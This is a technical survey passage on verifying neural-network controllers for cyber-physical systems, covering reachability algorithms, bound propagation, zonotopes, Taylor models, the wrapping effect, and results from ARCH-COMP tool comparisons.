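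A proof may also cover only the moments at which the policy acts. Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, study an object whose position, velocity and acceleration must all stay between −10 and 10. Suppose it starts at position 9 with velocity 6, and the controller holds the acceleration at −10 for 1.5 seconds. It ends at position 6.75 with velocity −9, which is allowed, but after half a second it was at position 10.75, outside the allowed range. The formula for the state after 1.5 seconds is exact, so the violation is missed only because the states in between aren't checked. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in methods that evaluate temporal formulas on samples, where assuming that a signal stays constant between samples can be too coarse.

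### Replacing continuous motion with steps

Many tools cannot handle continuous motion at all and need a next-state rule. ARCH-COMP obtains one with forward Euler integration, which takes the rate of change at the start of a step and applies it for the whole step. The formula in *Closing the Loop* has this form. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problem instances with sampled runs and marked four whose specifications do not hold. In the competition, with continuous motion, three of these four came out differently:

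| Instance | Continuous motion, action held | Continuous motion, continuous feedback | Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, reach a goal (sigmoid network) | verified | verified | fails |
| TORA, reach a goal (tanh network) | verified | verified | fails |
| Single pendulum | verified | falsified | fails |
| Airplane | falsified | not reported | fails |

The appendix to *Closing the Loop* uses the same initial sets, goals and time limits as the competition for TORA and the pendulum, so the failures are not due to a harder verification problem.

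For the two TORA instances, the step length alone is enough to cause the failure. Let x₁ be the cart's position and x₂ its velocity. The real motion keeps x₁² + x₂² constant, apart from the small effect of the rotating weight, so the state moves around a circle. An Euler step of length δ multiplies this quantity by 1 + δ². With δ = 0.5 the factor is 1.25, and the radius grows from about 0.88 to about 2.7 in ten steps. The whole goal lies within 0.93 of the origin. While the radius is still close to that, the state is on the wrong part of the circle, and the weight can change the velocity by at most 0.05 per step, which is too little to bring the state to the goal. No policy can reach the goal in this version, so the failure is not evidence about the quality of the two networks.

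For the pendulum, the Euler rule delays the torque's effect on the angle by one step. In the first step, the angle changes by 0.05 times the starting velocity, whatever the policy does. From the worst starting state, the angle therefore rises from 1.175 to 1.185 radians, although it must fall to 1 within half a second. In continuous motion, the torque begins to slow the rise at once. This delay recurs at every step and may be enough to keep the angle from reaching 1 in time.

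A third TORA instance requires all four state variables to stay between −2 and 2, but no run can do so with the 20 one-second steps given in the appendix. A run that starts with x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = −0.65 has x₁ near −2.6 after three steps. The weight can shift this value by at most 0.3, and a similar calculation shows that runs from every other start also leave the range. Yet the results table lists several tools as having certified this instance. The times for two older tools, 562 and 984 seconds, match those in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, where the step is 0.1 seconds. The certified result therefore probably covers 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds of motion, instead of the 20 seconds the competition requires.

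A proof that uses Euler steps can still hold for continuous motion if it accounts for their error. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) bounds the error of one step, assuming limits on how quickly the relevant functions can change, and derives conditions under which a discrete-time check is sufficient for the continuous system. Schutz and colleagues treat the error as a bounded disturbance that grows until the next measurement and then resets. Akinwande and colleagues do not account for this error, so their results apply only to the Euler version.

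### What to look for in a stated result

- the equations of motion and, if the model moves in steps, the integration method and step length
- what the policy observes, how often, and what happens to its action between readings
- any scaling of the network's inputs and outputs
- the bounds on disturbances to the state and the observation, and whether these may change during a run
- the initial set for which the proof succeeded, which may be smaller than the benchmark's
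- the exact unsafe or goal set, and whether the property applies at every instant or only at the steps
- the horizon in seconds as well as in steps
- for a falsified property, a run that violates it

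## Computing every state reachable in a fixed number of steps

The most direct way to verify a closed-loop system over a finite horizon is to propagate the initial set forward one step at a time. Each computed set Eₜ (E for enclosure) over-approximates the true reachable set Rₜ.

### The forward algorithm

Set E₀ = X₀ and check that it contains no unsafe state. Then, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Enclose the policy's outputs over Eₜ. For a policy that picks from a short list, find every action that could score highest somewhere in Eₜ.
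2. Enclose the dynamics by replacing f with a simpler function and a bound on the error.
3. Combine the two enclosures and add the disturbance. The result, Eₜ₊₁, contains every possible next state.
4. Test whether Eₜ₊₁ contains an unsafe state. If it does, stop and return "unknown".
5. If t + 1 = T, return "verified". Otherwise repeat from step 1 with Eₜ₊₁.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove by induction that this procedure is sound. With a disturbance added, their proof has two lines:

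E₀ = X₀ = R₀

if Eₜ ⊇ Rₜ, then Eₜ₊₁ ⊇ g(Eₜ) + W ⊇ g(Rₜ) + W = Rₜ₊₁

Steps 1 to 3 guarantee the first inclusion in the second line. The second holds because adding states to a set never removes any successors. Every computed set therefore contains the true one, so if no computed set intersects U, no run enters U. The proof works for any kind of enclosure, so tool builders can choose one for speed or precision without losing soundness. It assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a strictly sound tool has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

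### Intervals and a false alarm

Interval arithmetic, the enclosure that takes the least computation, stores only the lowest and highest value of each quantity and calculates with those. In the running example without disturbance, adding ranges this way gave [−1.5, 1] and then [−2, 1], so the algorithm stops at the second step with a false alarm.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) criticizes earlier methods for treating state and action as independent in this way, since a real policy would hardly ever apply both of its extreme actions at every state. The error also depends on how one writes the formula. The same one-step map can be written as g(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and interval arithmetic on this form gives the exact range, [−1, 0.5]. For a large network, nobody knows in advance which form will keep the error small.

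### Two lines around a ReLU

A linear relaxation encloses a nonlinear function between two linear ones, so that the bounds on u still depend on x. Suppose the input of a ReLU lies between l and h. If l and h have the same sign, the ReLU is linear on that range and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < h, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the bounds

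αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ h(x − l)/(h − l)

where α may be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope is free.

On [−1, 1] the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. The policy multiplies the ReLU by −0.5, which swaps the two bounds, and adding x gives

0.75x − 0.25 ≤ g(x) ≤ (1 − 0.5α)x

The left side is lowest at x = −1, where it equals −1. The right side is highest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 1 the result is E₁ = [−1, 0.5], the exact reachable set. On this smaller set the upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, so

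(5/6)x − 1/6 ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.5x

and E₂ = [−1, 0.25], which is exact again. The false alarm has disappeared.

With α = 0, the computed set would be [−1, 1] at every step. That would still prove that no run reaches −2, because α doesn't affect the lower end. But it wouldn't prove that x is at most 0.6 after the first step, as α = 1 does.

The slope that gives the tightest bound on the policy's output can give the loosest bound on the next state. Since u ≤ −0.5αx, choosing α = 0 gives the exact bound u ≤ 0, while α = 1 gives only u ≤ 0.5, but α = 1 gives the tighter bound on the next state. A tool should therefore choose the slope by its effect on the final quantity to be bounded. α-CROWN, a method for bounding neural networks, does this by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound wherever the search stops.

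### From one ReLU to a whole network

CROWN, the method that α-CROWN extends, combines such lines across many layers. To find a lower bound on an output, it starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unit by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Each line depends on the unit's input, which is a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
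4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the output. Its minimum over a box occurs where each input is at the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and at the upper end if the coefficient is negative, so no search is needed.

Two steps of the running example behave like a network with two layers. The last ReLU gives x₂ ≥ (5/6)x₁ − 1/6. The coefficient of x₁ is positive, so the lower bound x₁ ≥ 0.75x₀ − 0.25 takes its place, and the result is

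x₂ ≥ 0.625x₀ − 0.375

At x₀ = −1 this gives −1, the exact minimum. Interval arithmetic would have kept only the range of x₁, not how x₁ depends on x₀.

The lines for a unit depend on l and h, the bounds on its input. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest way to get these bounds, and the one that makes them tightest, is to first run the same backward calculation for every unit in the earlier layers. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and graphics processors (GPUs) can run many passes in parallel. β-CROWN extends the method further by adding the constraints that arise when a verifier splits the problem into cases where a unit is fixed as on or off.

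Bound propagation also works for functions other than neural networks. Li and colleagues apply it to any calculation made of elementary operations, provided that each operation has linear bounds. For a product xy, with lower limits lₓ and l_y on the two factors, one such bound is

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y

So a single calculation can enclose the policy and the dynamics together. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues also chain all time steps into one graph, which lets them bound a late state directly in terms of the initial one, as in the calculation of x₂ above. They handle functions of several variables as single units, whereas Li and colleagues break them into elementary operations.

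### CROWN inside a feedback loop

Everett and colleagues put CROWN into the forward algorithm in 2021. Their basic method assumes linear dynamics,

x′ = Ax + Bu + c + ω

where c is a known input and ω a bounded disturbance. At each step, CROWN encloses the policy between linear functions for the current set. The next set is a box or a polytope (a region with flat faces) whose face directions are fixed in advance, so the method only has to find how far out each face must lie. For each component of the action, it takes the upper line if a larger action pushes the state outwards through that face and the lower line otherwise. This leaves a linear function of the current state to maximize. If the current set is a polytope, that is a linear program, a standard optimization problem with linear constraints. For a box there is a closed formula, which Everett and colleagues found to be about ten times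 faster.

The method also handles noise in the observation. Suppose the policy in the running example receives x + d, with d anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. The ReLU's input now lies in [−1.1, 1.1], and its upper line is 0.5(x + d + 1.1). With the worst d, the next state is at least 0.75x − 0.3, so the lower bound after one step is −1.05. The true minimum is still −1, because the policy does not push when the true state is −1. The bound is therefore no longer exact, but it is only 0.05 too low.

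In experiments, the method produced bounds five times tighter than those of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimization, and took 1/150 of the time. The bounds were tighter because the method split the initial set into many small pieces, which was practical because linear bounds are so fast to compute. On an undivided set, the linear bounds were looser than those of the earlier method.

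### Boxes, zonotopes and other shapes

The shape of the computed sets determines which relations between variables survive from one step to the next. In one dimension every connected set is an interval, so the running example shows the difference only if one looks at pairs (x, u). In the first step, the true pairs form a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, −0.5). Four common representations enclose it as follows:

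| Representation | Enclosure of the pairs | Range of x + u | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | rectangle | [−1.5, 1] | very low, but all relations are lost |
| Zonotope | parallelogram | [−1, 0.75] | matrix multiplication; the description grows |
| Polynomial zonotope | curved band | [−1, 0.625] | faster growth; exact ranges are hard to compute |
| Star set | triangle | [−1, 0.5] | a linear program for most bounds |

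A *zonotope* consists of a center and a list of vectors called generators. Each generator has a coefficient that may take any value from −1 to 1. The parallelogram in the table is

x = ζ₁, u = −0.125 − 0.25ζ₁ + 0.125ζ₂

and the shared coefficient ζ₁ records that a higher x goes with a lower u. To apply a linear map, a tool multiplies the center and the generators by a matrix. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centers and joins the lists of generators. The lists therefore get longer, and tools shorten them from time to time at some loss of precision. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) gives each coefficient a permanent label, so that state and action continue to share coefficients all the way around the loop. A limit on the number of labels keeps the cost under control.

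A zonotope is symmetric about its center, so it cannot be a triangle. Polytopes can have any convex shape with flat sides, but adding or projecting them can take a lot of computation in high dimensions. A *star set* keeps the center and generators of a zonotope but replaces the fixed ranges of the coefficients with linear inequalities. A *constrained zonotope* keeps the ranges and adds linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses constrained zonotopes to compute exact and over-approximated reachable sets for linear dynamics, and linear programs to prove that a set avoids the unsafe region.

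A ReLU network allows an exact calculation because it is linear wherever no unit switches. The method splits the set at every unit that could be either on or off and follows each piece separately. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* that v units can produce up to 2ᵛ pieces. NNV, a tool based on star sets, offers both the exact calculation and a coarser one. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, list NNV among that year's participants, but it did not take part in 2026.

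A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of coefficients, so its sides can curve. Kochdumper and colleagues replace each ReLU that may switch with a quadratic function and a bound on the error. On [−1, 1], one of their formulas gives 0.25(x + 1)², and the true ReLU lies at most 0.25 below that curve. The band for an ordinary zonotope is twice as high. Substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial, so this representation can also pass through polynomial dynamics without further approximation.

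But the exact range of a polynomial zonotope is hard to find. The quick formula that Kochdumper and colleagues use treats ζ and ζ² as unrelated. In the running example it gives [−1, 0.75] for the next state, which is no better than the ordinary zonotope's range. The triangle gives a tighter range here because there is only one ReLU and the dynamics are linear. On randomly generated networks with 50 hidden units and two outputs, Kochdumper and colleagues got tighter enclosures from polynomial zonotopes than from star sets, because the true output sets were not convex.

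### Enclosing the motion between two actions

In continuous time, the state keeps changing while the actuator holds the action. A verifier needs the set of states reachable at the next reading, to continue the algorithm, and a set covering all states reachable between readings, to catch violations there. A *Taylor model* can supply both. It consists of a polynomial in the starting state and time, and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error.

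Suppose the state in the running example also decays by itself, so that dx/dt = u − x. The policy reads a state x₀ between 0 and 1 and holds u = −0.5x₀ for a tenth of a second. Expanding the solution in powers of t up to t² gives

p(t) = x₀(1 − 1.5t + 0.75t²)

To bound the error, guess that the true state is always p(t) + r(t) with r(t) in [−0.0003, 0.0003]. Any solution must satisfy

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (u − x(s)) ds

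Putting the guess into the right-hand side gives p(t) − 0.25x₀t³ minus the integral of r. For t up to 0.1, this result minus p(t) stays between −0.00028 and 0.00003, which is inside the guessed remainder. The right-hand side therefore maps every function in the guessed band to another function in the band, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the band contains the true motion. If the check fails, the tool can try a wider remainder or a shorter time interval.

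At t = 0.1, the Taylor model becomes 0.8575x₀ plus the remainder, and the next control period starts from it. To check safety, the tool evaluates the same polynomial over all t from 0 to 0.1. Because x₀ remains a variable, the enclosure still links later states to the starting states they came from.

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) combined Taylor models of this kind with neural network policies. Their tool, Sherlock, approximates the network with a polynomial so that the action can be included in the Taylor model of the state. Building such a polynomial unit by unit is difficult with ReLU, which has no derivative at zero and therefore no Taylor expansion there. *POLAR*, a framework for closed-loop systems, approximates the activation functions with Bernstein polynomials, which only require the function to be continuous, and uses Taylor model arithmetic for everything else.

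Taylor expansions can be inaccurate over wide sets even when the function is smooth. An expansion is very accurate near its center, but it converges only out to the distance of the function's nearest singularity, which may be at a complex number. For 1/(1 + 25x²) expanded around 0, that distance is 0.2. Xie and Alanwar found that a degree-10 Taylor enclosure of this function on [−1, 1] was 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree made it wider still. A Chebyshev polynomial fitted to the whole interval gave an enclosure 1.3 times the true width.

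This matters for policies that use sigmoid functions to switch between modes, because a sharper switch brings the breakdown point closer. Using Chebyshev polynomials changed some of Xie and Alanwar's closed-loop verdicts from "unknown" to "proven", though the two methods gave identical results for polynomial dynamics. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a step-by-step numerical version of the dynamics, and extending them to continuous motion would require a separate error bound for each step.

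### How four current tools combine the parts

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes to represent both the network and the dynamics. In each control period, it passes the current set through the network and attaches the resulting actions to the states as extra variables that stay constant until the next reading. States and actions share coefficients, which preserves the relation between them. CORA then computes a set that encloses the motion, checks that set against the specification and drops the extra variables. These steps take only simple matrix operations, and in 2022 Kochdumper and colleagues reported shorter times than rival tools on most of their benchmarks. But the description of the set grows with every layer. For deep networks, they recommend shortening it repeatedly or using linear approximations in some layers, which add no generators to the polynomial part.

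CROWN-Reach assigns the two parts to different methods. Bound propagation encloses the network between linear functions, and Flow\*, an older tool for continuous systems, encloses the motion with Taylor models. A linear function of a Taylor model is another Taylor model, so the two results fit together without first turning the state into a box. In the running example, the parallelogram corresponds to

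u = −0.25x − 0.125 + [−0.125, 0.125]

and x can be whatever polynomial the previous period produced. This design suits large networks, since bound propagation runs on GPUs and works for many architectures. The Taylor models run on ordinary processors. As Sasaki and colleagues describe it, the tool also splits the set of states to tighten its results and samples runs to look for violations.

JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the motion but sends zonotopes through the network, so it must convert between them in every control period. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, keep the linear part of the Taylor model exactly and put a box around the rest. If a polynomial contains 0.6x² and x lies in [−1, 1], that term becomes 0.3 ± 0.3. They then convert the network's output zonotope into a Taylor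 model for the action but keep the state's original Taylor model, which preserves the relations among the state variables.

But the action's Taylor model has its own variables, which loses much of the link between a state and its action. Kochdumper and colleagues say that lost dependencies are JuliaReach's main bottleneck. In return, the method needs almost no access to the internals of either analysis, and developers can replace one without changing the other. Schilling and colleagues were the first to analyze every benchmark of the 2021 competition. JuliaReach's Taylor models use interval arithmetic, which also accounts for rounding errors.

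immrax follows only the boundaries of a box. A run can leave the box through its lower face for some variable only while that variable is at its lower bound. It is therefore enough to find the lowest rate of change on that face and move the face at that rate. With n state variables, this gives a system of 2n equations for the lower and upper bounds, and a single trajectory of this system encloses all runs. In the running example with continuous feedback, dx/dt = −0.5 · ReLU(x), the lower bound stays at −1 and the upper one shrinks as e^(−0.5t). After one second the box is [−1, 0.61], which is exact.

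A box in several dimensions loses the relations between variables, although immrax uses CROWN to preserve part of the interaction between the policy and the dynamics when it calculates the rates. A newer algorithm in the tool replaces the box with a polytope that moves along a central run. immrax is also fast. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) divided the initial set of a vehicle model into 1,296 pieces, and immrax enclosed the runs from all of them in 0.2 seconds on a GPU, compared with 11 seconds on a CPU. The whole calculation is differentiable, so a training procedure can adjust a policy to make its computed sets smaller.

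The timed computations are less rigorous than the theory. The guarantee applies to the exact trajectory of the 2n equations, but the fastest runs used Euler integration, which adds its own error. Harapanahalli and colleagues also noted that immrax did not yet bound rounding errors. Both errors may be tiny, but if the gap between the computed bound and the unsafe set is even smaller, the bound does not prove safety.

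## Why computed sets grow too large, and what can be done

A verifier can return "unknown" for a safe system because its computed sets are too large or because its time limit runs out. In a closed loop, even a small excess matters because each computed set is the starting point for the next. If every step makes the set 5% too wide, after 50 steps it is more than 11 times as wide as it should be. The excess can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

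### The wrapping effect

Suppose the state has two variables and every step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. The initial set is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner. A tool that stores only boxes must enclose it in an upright square with sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates this larger square, including its four empty corners, and the tool encloses the result again. After ten steps the side has grown by a factor of

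(√2)¹⁰ = 32

while the true square has not grown at all. This is the *wrapping effect*. It occurs here although the dynamics are linear and the arithmetic is exact. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, give the general factor for a rotation by an angle θ, which is |cos θ| + |sin θ| per step.

For linear dynamics x′ = Ax, each step multiplies the true set by A, but it multiplies the widths of the computed box by |A|, which is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains that the box can therefore grow exponentially even when every run converges to a single point. For example, if each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.8, a square set of states shrinks to about a tenth of its original width after ten steps, but the computed square is 3.4 times as wide as the original.

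Wrapping does not occur in some systems. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves that if no entry of the matrix is negative, each computed box is the smallest box that contains the true set, after any number of steps. Feedback often breaks this condition. For example, a policy that lowers the velocity when the position is too high introduces a negative entry.

### Other sources of excess

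The running example has only one variable, so its reachable sets are intervals, and boxes represent them exactly. Its false alarm at step two occurs instead because the analysis does not keep track of how the action depends on the state.

Loose bounds inside the network are a separate reason the sets grow too large. Even if a tool keeps the link between state and action, the two lines that bound a ReLU may be far apart, as they were with the slope α = 0. The same happens in the dynamics when a tool replaces a sine or a product with linear bounds.

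The true reachable set can also have a shape that no single convex set fits closely. Zhang and Yap illustrate this with the equations dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = x², where x starts between −1 and 1 and y starts at 0. After one unit of time, the reachable set is the curve y = x². However accurate the solver is, any convex set that contains both ends of the curve, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), must also contain (0, 1), which is about 0.62 away from the curve in the max norm.

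### Finding the cause

Simulation gives a rough first test of whether the computed sets are too large. If sampled runs stay far from the unsafe set while the computed sets overlap it, the overlap is probably due to over-approximation. Comparing the runs with the computed sets at each step also shows where they begin to differ.

An engineer can repeat that step and change one thing at a time. Fixing the action at a single value takes the network out of the calculation, so any remaining excess comes from the dynamics or the shape of the sets. In a ReLU network, counting the hidden units that could be either on or off shows how much of the network is uncertain. Akinwande and colleagues found only seven such units out of 500 in their first pass on the unicycle benchmark. Across the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, they attribute most of the error that affects their bounds to the dynamics.

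Shrinking the initial set reduces the two errors at different rates. For a smooth function, the gap between the enclosing lines shrinks roughly with the square of the set's width, so halving the width cuts this error to about a quarter. The error from wrapping shrinks only in proportion to the width, so a square half as wide still ends up 32 times too wide relative to its starting width after ten rotations.

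### Sets that turn with the motion

A zonotope avoids the wrapping in the rotation example because rotating its generators rotates the whole set exactly. But the disturbances at each step add generators. With two state variables and an independent disturbance on each, an initial box has two generators and the set after 50 steps has 102. Every ReLU that could be on or off adds more.

If a tool reduces the number of generators by enclosing some of them in a box, the wrapping effect can return. *RAZeR* (2026) shows this for a tool that reduces the zonotope as far as possible after every step. It argues for measuring a reduction's effect over the whole analysis, because a reduction that adds little volume now can still leave a shape that grows much larger in later steps.

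Another option is to keep boxes for the final answer but carry a rotated description of the set between steps. Zhang and Yap tested this on a rotating square 0.1 wide. Their algorithm had to cover the true set with small boxes that extended no more than 0.02 beyond it. It needed more and more boxes over time when it discarded the orientation after every step, but when it kept the orientation, it needed 85 at each of the nine times they checked.

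### Splitting the initial set

Splitting divides the initial set into pieces and analyzes each one separately. Every run starts in some piece, so the union of the results contains all runs. The system is safe if every piece is safe.

In the running example without disturbance, splitting the initial set at zero delays the false alarm from interval arithmetic from step two to step four. The policy outputs zero on [−1, 0], so this piece never moves. The piece [0, 1] becomes [−0.5, 1], then [−1, 1], [−1.5, 1] and [−2, 1]. Splitting [0, 1] again at 0.5 delays the false alarm to step seven. But both halves still grow, so a longer horizon needs more pieces.

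For the rotating square, a tool must divide each side into 32 parts, making 1,024 pieces, to keep each computed box no wider than the original square for ten steps. Every two further steps quadruple the number of pieces. Covering a curved set also takes many boxes. For the curve y = x², Zhang and Yap's algorithm used 213 boxes with a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 with a tolerance of 0.02.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables already gives 4,096 pieces, so tools try to split only where it helps. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which variable to split. The first chooses the variable with the widest range. The second multiplies the width of each variable's range by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound, and chooses the variable with the largest product. For example, if the bound is 0.1x +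 5y and the ranges of x and y have widths 1 and 0.1, the products are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second rule splits y even though x has the wider range. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, but it does not always give a better result.

*Branch-and-bound* splits only the pieces that remain undecided and discards those already proved safe. A GPU can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also uses an estimate of how fast the computed sets contract to choose when to split.

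### Carrying bounds across several steps

A tool can avoid boxing the set at every step by expressing a later state directly in terms of the initial one. For example, eight rotations by 45 degrees make a full turn, so their combined matrix is the identity. A tool that combines the eight steps before computing any ranges gets the original square back. Boxing the set after every step would instead produce a square 16 times as wide.

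This takes more computing time, because a backward calculation from step 50 has to pass through all 50 steps. Repeating it for every step from 1 to 50 takes 1,275 single-step passes, compared with 50 for the step-by-step method. The bounds are also inexact if the system is nonlinear. Each linear relaxation depends on input ranges that usually come from a preliminary step-by-step calculation, and if wrapping has made those ranges too wide, the relaxation will be loose.

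Akinwande and colleagues therefore use boxes by default. If a check fails at some step, they recompute the bounds for that step from the initial set.

### CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues' algorithm, CLIPPER, combines these bounds with branch-and-bound over the whole closed loop. To enclose a nonlinear function in the dynamics, it computes upper and lower values on a grid and fits one plane above them and one below. Like α-CROWN, it adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound.

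If the bound is inconclusive, CLIPPER splits either the range of a state variable at any step, including steps in the middle of a run, or the input range of a neuron. For a ReLU, splitting the input range means treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. CLIPPER runs one backward calculation to estimate how strongly the bound depends on each candidate, then picks the candidate with the largest effect and splits its range near the middle.

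The running example shows why splitting sets in the middle of a run is useful. Splitting the initial set at zero only delayed the false alarm. Suppose the tool also splits [−0.5, 1], the set computed from [0, 1], at zero. The negative part stays where it is, and the positive part again becomes [−0.5, 1]. If the tool repeats this split at every step, no computed set goes below −1 and the false alarm disappears. In this example, splitting the state at zero is the same as splitting the policy's only neuron.

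Akinwande and colleagues compared the two ways of splitting states on two benchmarks, using 96 pieces in each case. Allowing splits in the middle of a run made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial set, but took 25% and 15% longer.

CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 ARCH-COMP instances in their version with Euler steps, and CORA solved eight. An instance counts as solved if the tool certifies the specification or, where the specification is false, finishes computing the sets. CLIPPER certified six specifications and computed the sets for four false ones, while CORA certified five and computed the sets for three. CLIPPER's lead is one proof, for the attitude control of a rigid body, and one set computation, for an airplane that violates its specification. Both totals include the TORA instance whose specification no run satisfies with the stated one-second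 steps. In the continuous-time competition, CORA gave definite verdicts on both attitude control and the airplane within seven seconds.

CLIPPER is slower than CORA on systems whose direction of travel turns, probably because it uses boxes as its sets, which suffer from the wrapping effect. It took 79 seconds on the unicycle, while CORA took 13. On two robot navigation controllers it took 865 and 106 seconds, while CORA took 265 and 7. Neither tool solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problems.

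CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks, because splitting a state always had a larger estimated effect. The results therefore support splitting states mid-run, but they don't show whether neuron splits help in a closed loop. CLIPPER's treatment of the dynamics is also a compromise between the size of the computed set and computing time. On the unicycle, breaking products such as speed times the cosine of the heading into elementary functions made the set about 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long.

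A harder test used an emergency braking system whose policy takes images as input. The state consists only of the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, but a second neural network generates the image for each distance. An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak combined at most three control steps and left 3,868 of 10,000 regions of the state space undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,116 of these safe. They did not need to analyze the network for some of them, because drag alone would stop the car in time. The other 2,752 are still undecided.

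### What the tools could verify in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report on a competition that allows a broader comparison, because each team ran its own tool on the same hardware. The table shows the instances that were hardest for the tools or on which their results differed most. "Pieces" means parts of the initial set.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown |
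| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 s, 225 pieces | verified, 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result reported | unknown |
| Cart-pole | verified for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown | no result reported |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s, 640 pieces | not verified |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s, 25 pieces | verified, 7.6 s |

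The fourth tool, immrax, has reported results for six instances. Only one of them, the navigation controller trained on sets, is in this table. Immrax verified it in 33 seconds with 225 pieces and continuous feedback.

No tool is best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach. But CORA failed on the double pendulum, which has only four variables but strongly nonlinear motion, while the two tools that split the initial set succeeded. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found a run in which the pendulum's other controller, labelled "more robust", violates its specification. That specification allows a narrower range of angles and speeds than the first controller's, so the result does not show that the "more robust" controller is worse.

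In spacecraft docking, the size of the computed set is probably an obstacle in addition to the curved speed limit. The CORA team reports that the set "explodes over time" while the simulated runs look stable, so it would also be too large to verify many simpler specifications.

The cart-pole policy acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so it makes 500 decisions, while the quadrotor policy makes 50. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets too large. The tool has to enclose the network's outputs again at each decision, and each enclosure can lose some of the link between state and action. If this loss widened the set by 1% per decision, the set would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 decisions and 145 times its correct width after 500.

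Shorter steps can also make wrapping worse, even when the motion is the same. If the square makes one full turn in four steps of 90 degrees, with a new box drawn around it after every step, the box doesn't grow, because the square's sides line up with it each time. Eight steps of 45 degrees make the final box 16 times too wide, 36 steps of 10 degrees about 199 times, and 360 steps of one degree about 480 times. Each smaller rotation adds less excess than a 45-degree one, but there are enough of them to make the total larger. Tools that keep the orientation of the set avoid this particular growth.

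The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons, 12 inputs and six outputs that act on the system, so network size alone does not explain the remaining failures. Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. The tools entered in both 2025 and 2026 gave essentially the same verdicts each year, although JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) also found results comparable to the previous year's, with slightly shorter times for some tools.

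### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Training a policy differently can also make it easier to verify, without changing the verifier. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets and needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the other.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this training works. They start from a standard algorithm with two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. Ordinary training changes the actor so that the critic's estimate goes up. In the set-based version, each training step does the following:

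1. Replace the observed state with a small box around it, which covers every permitted error in the observation.
2. Pass the whole box through the actor to enclose all the actions it might choose.
3. Move the center of this set of actions towards higher reward, as in ordinary training.
4. Shrink the set by adding a penalty on the logarithm of its width.

The penalty trains the policy to choose similar actions in similar states. It applies to single decisions, but it also helps when verifying whole runs, because a narrower range of actions adds less width to the next computed set.

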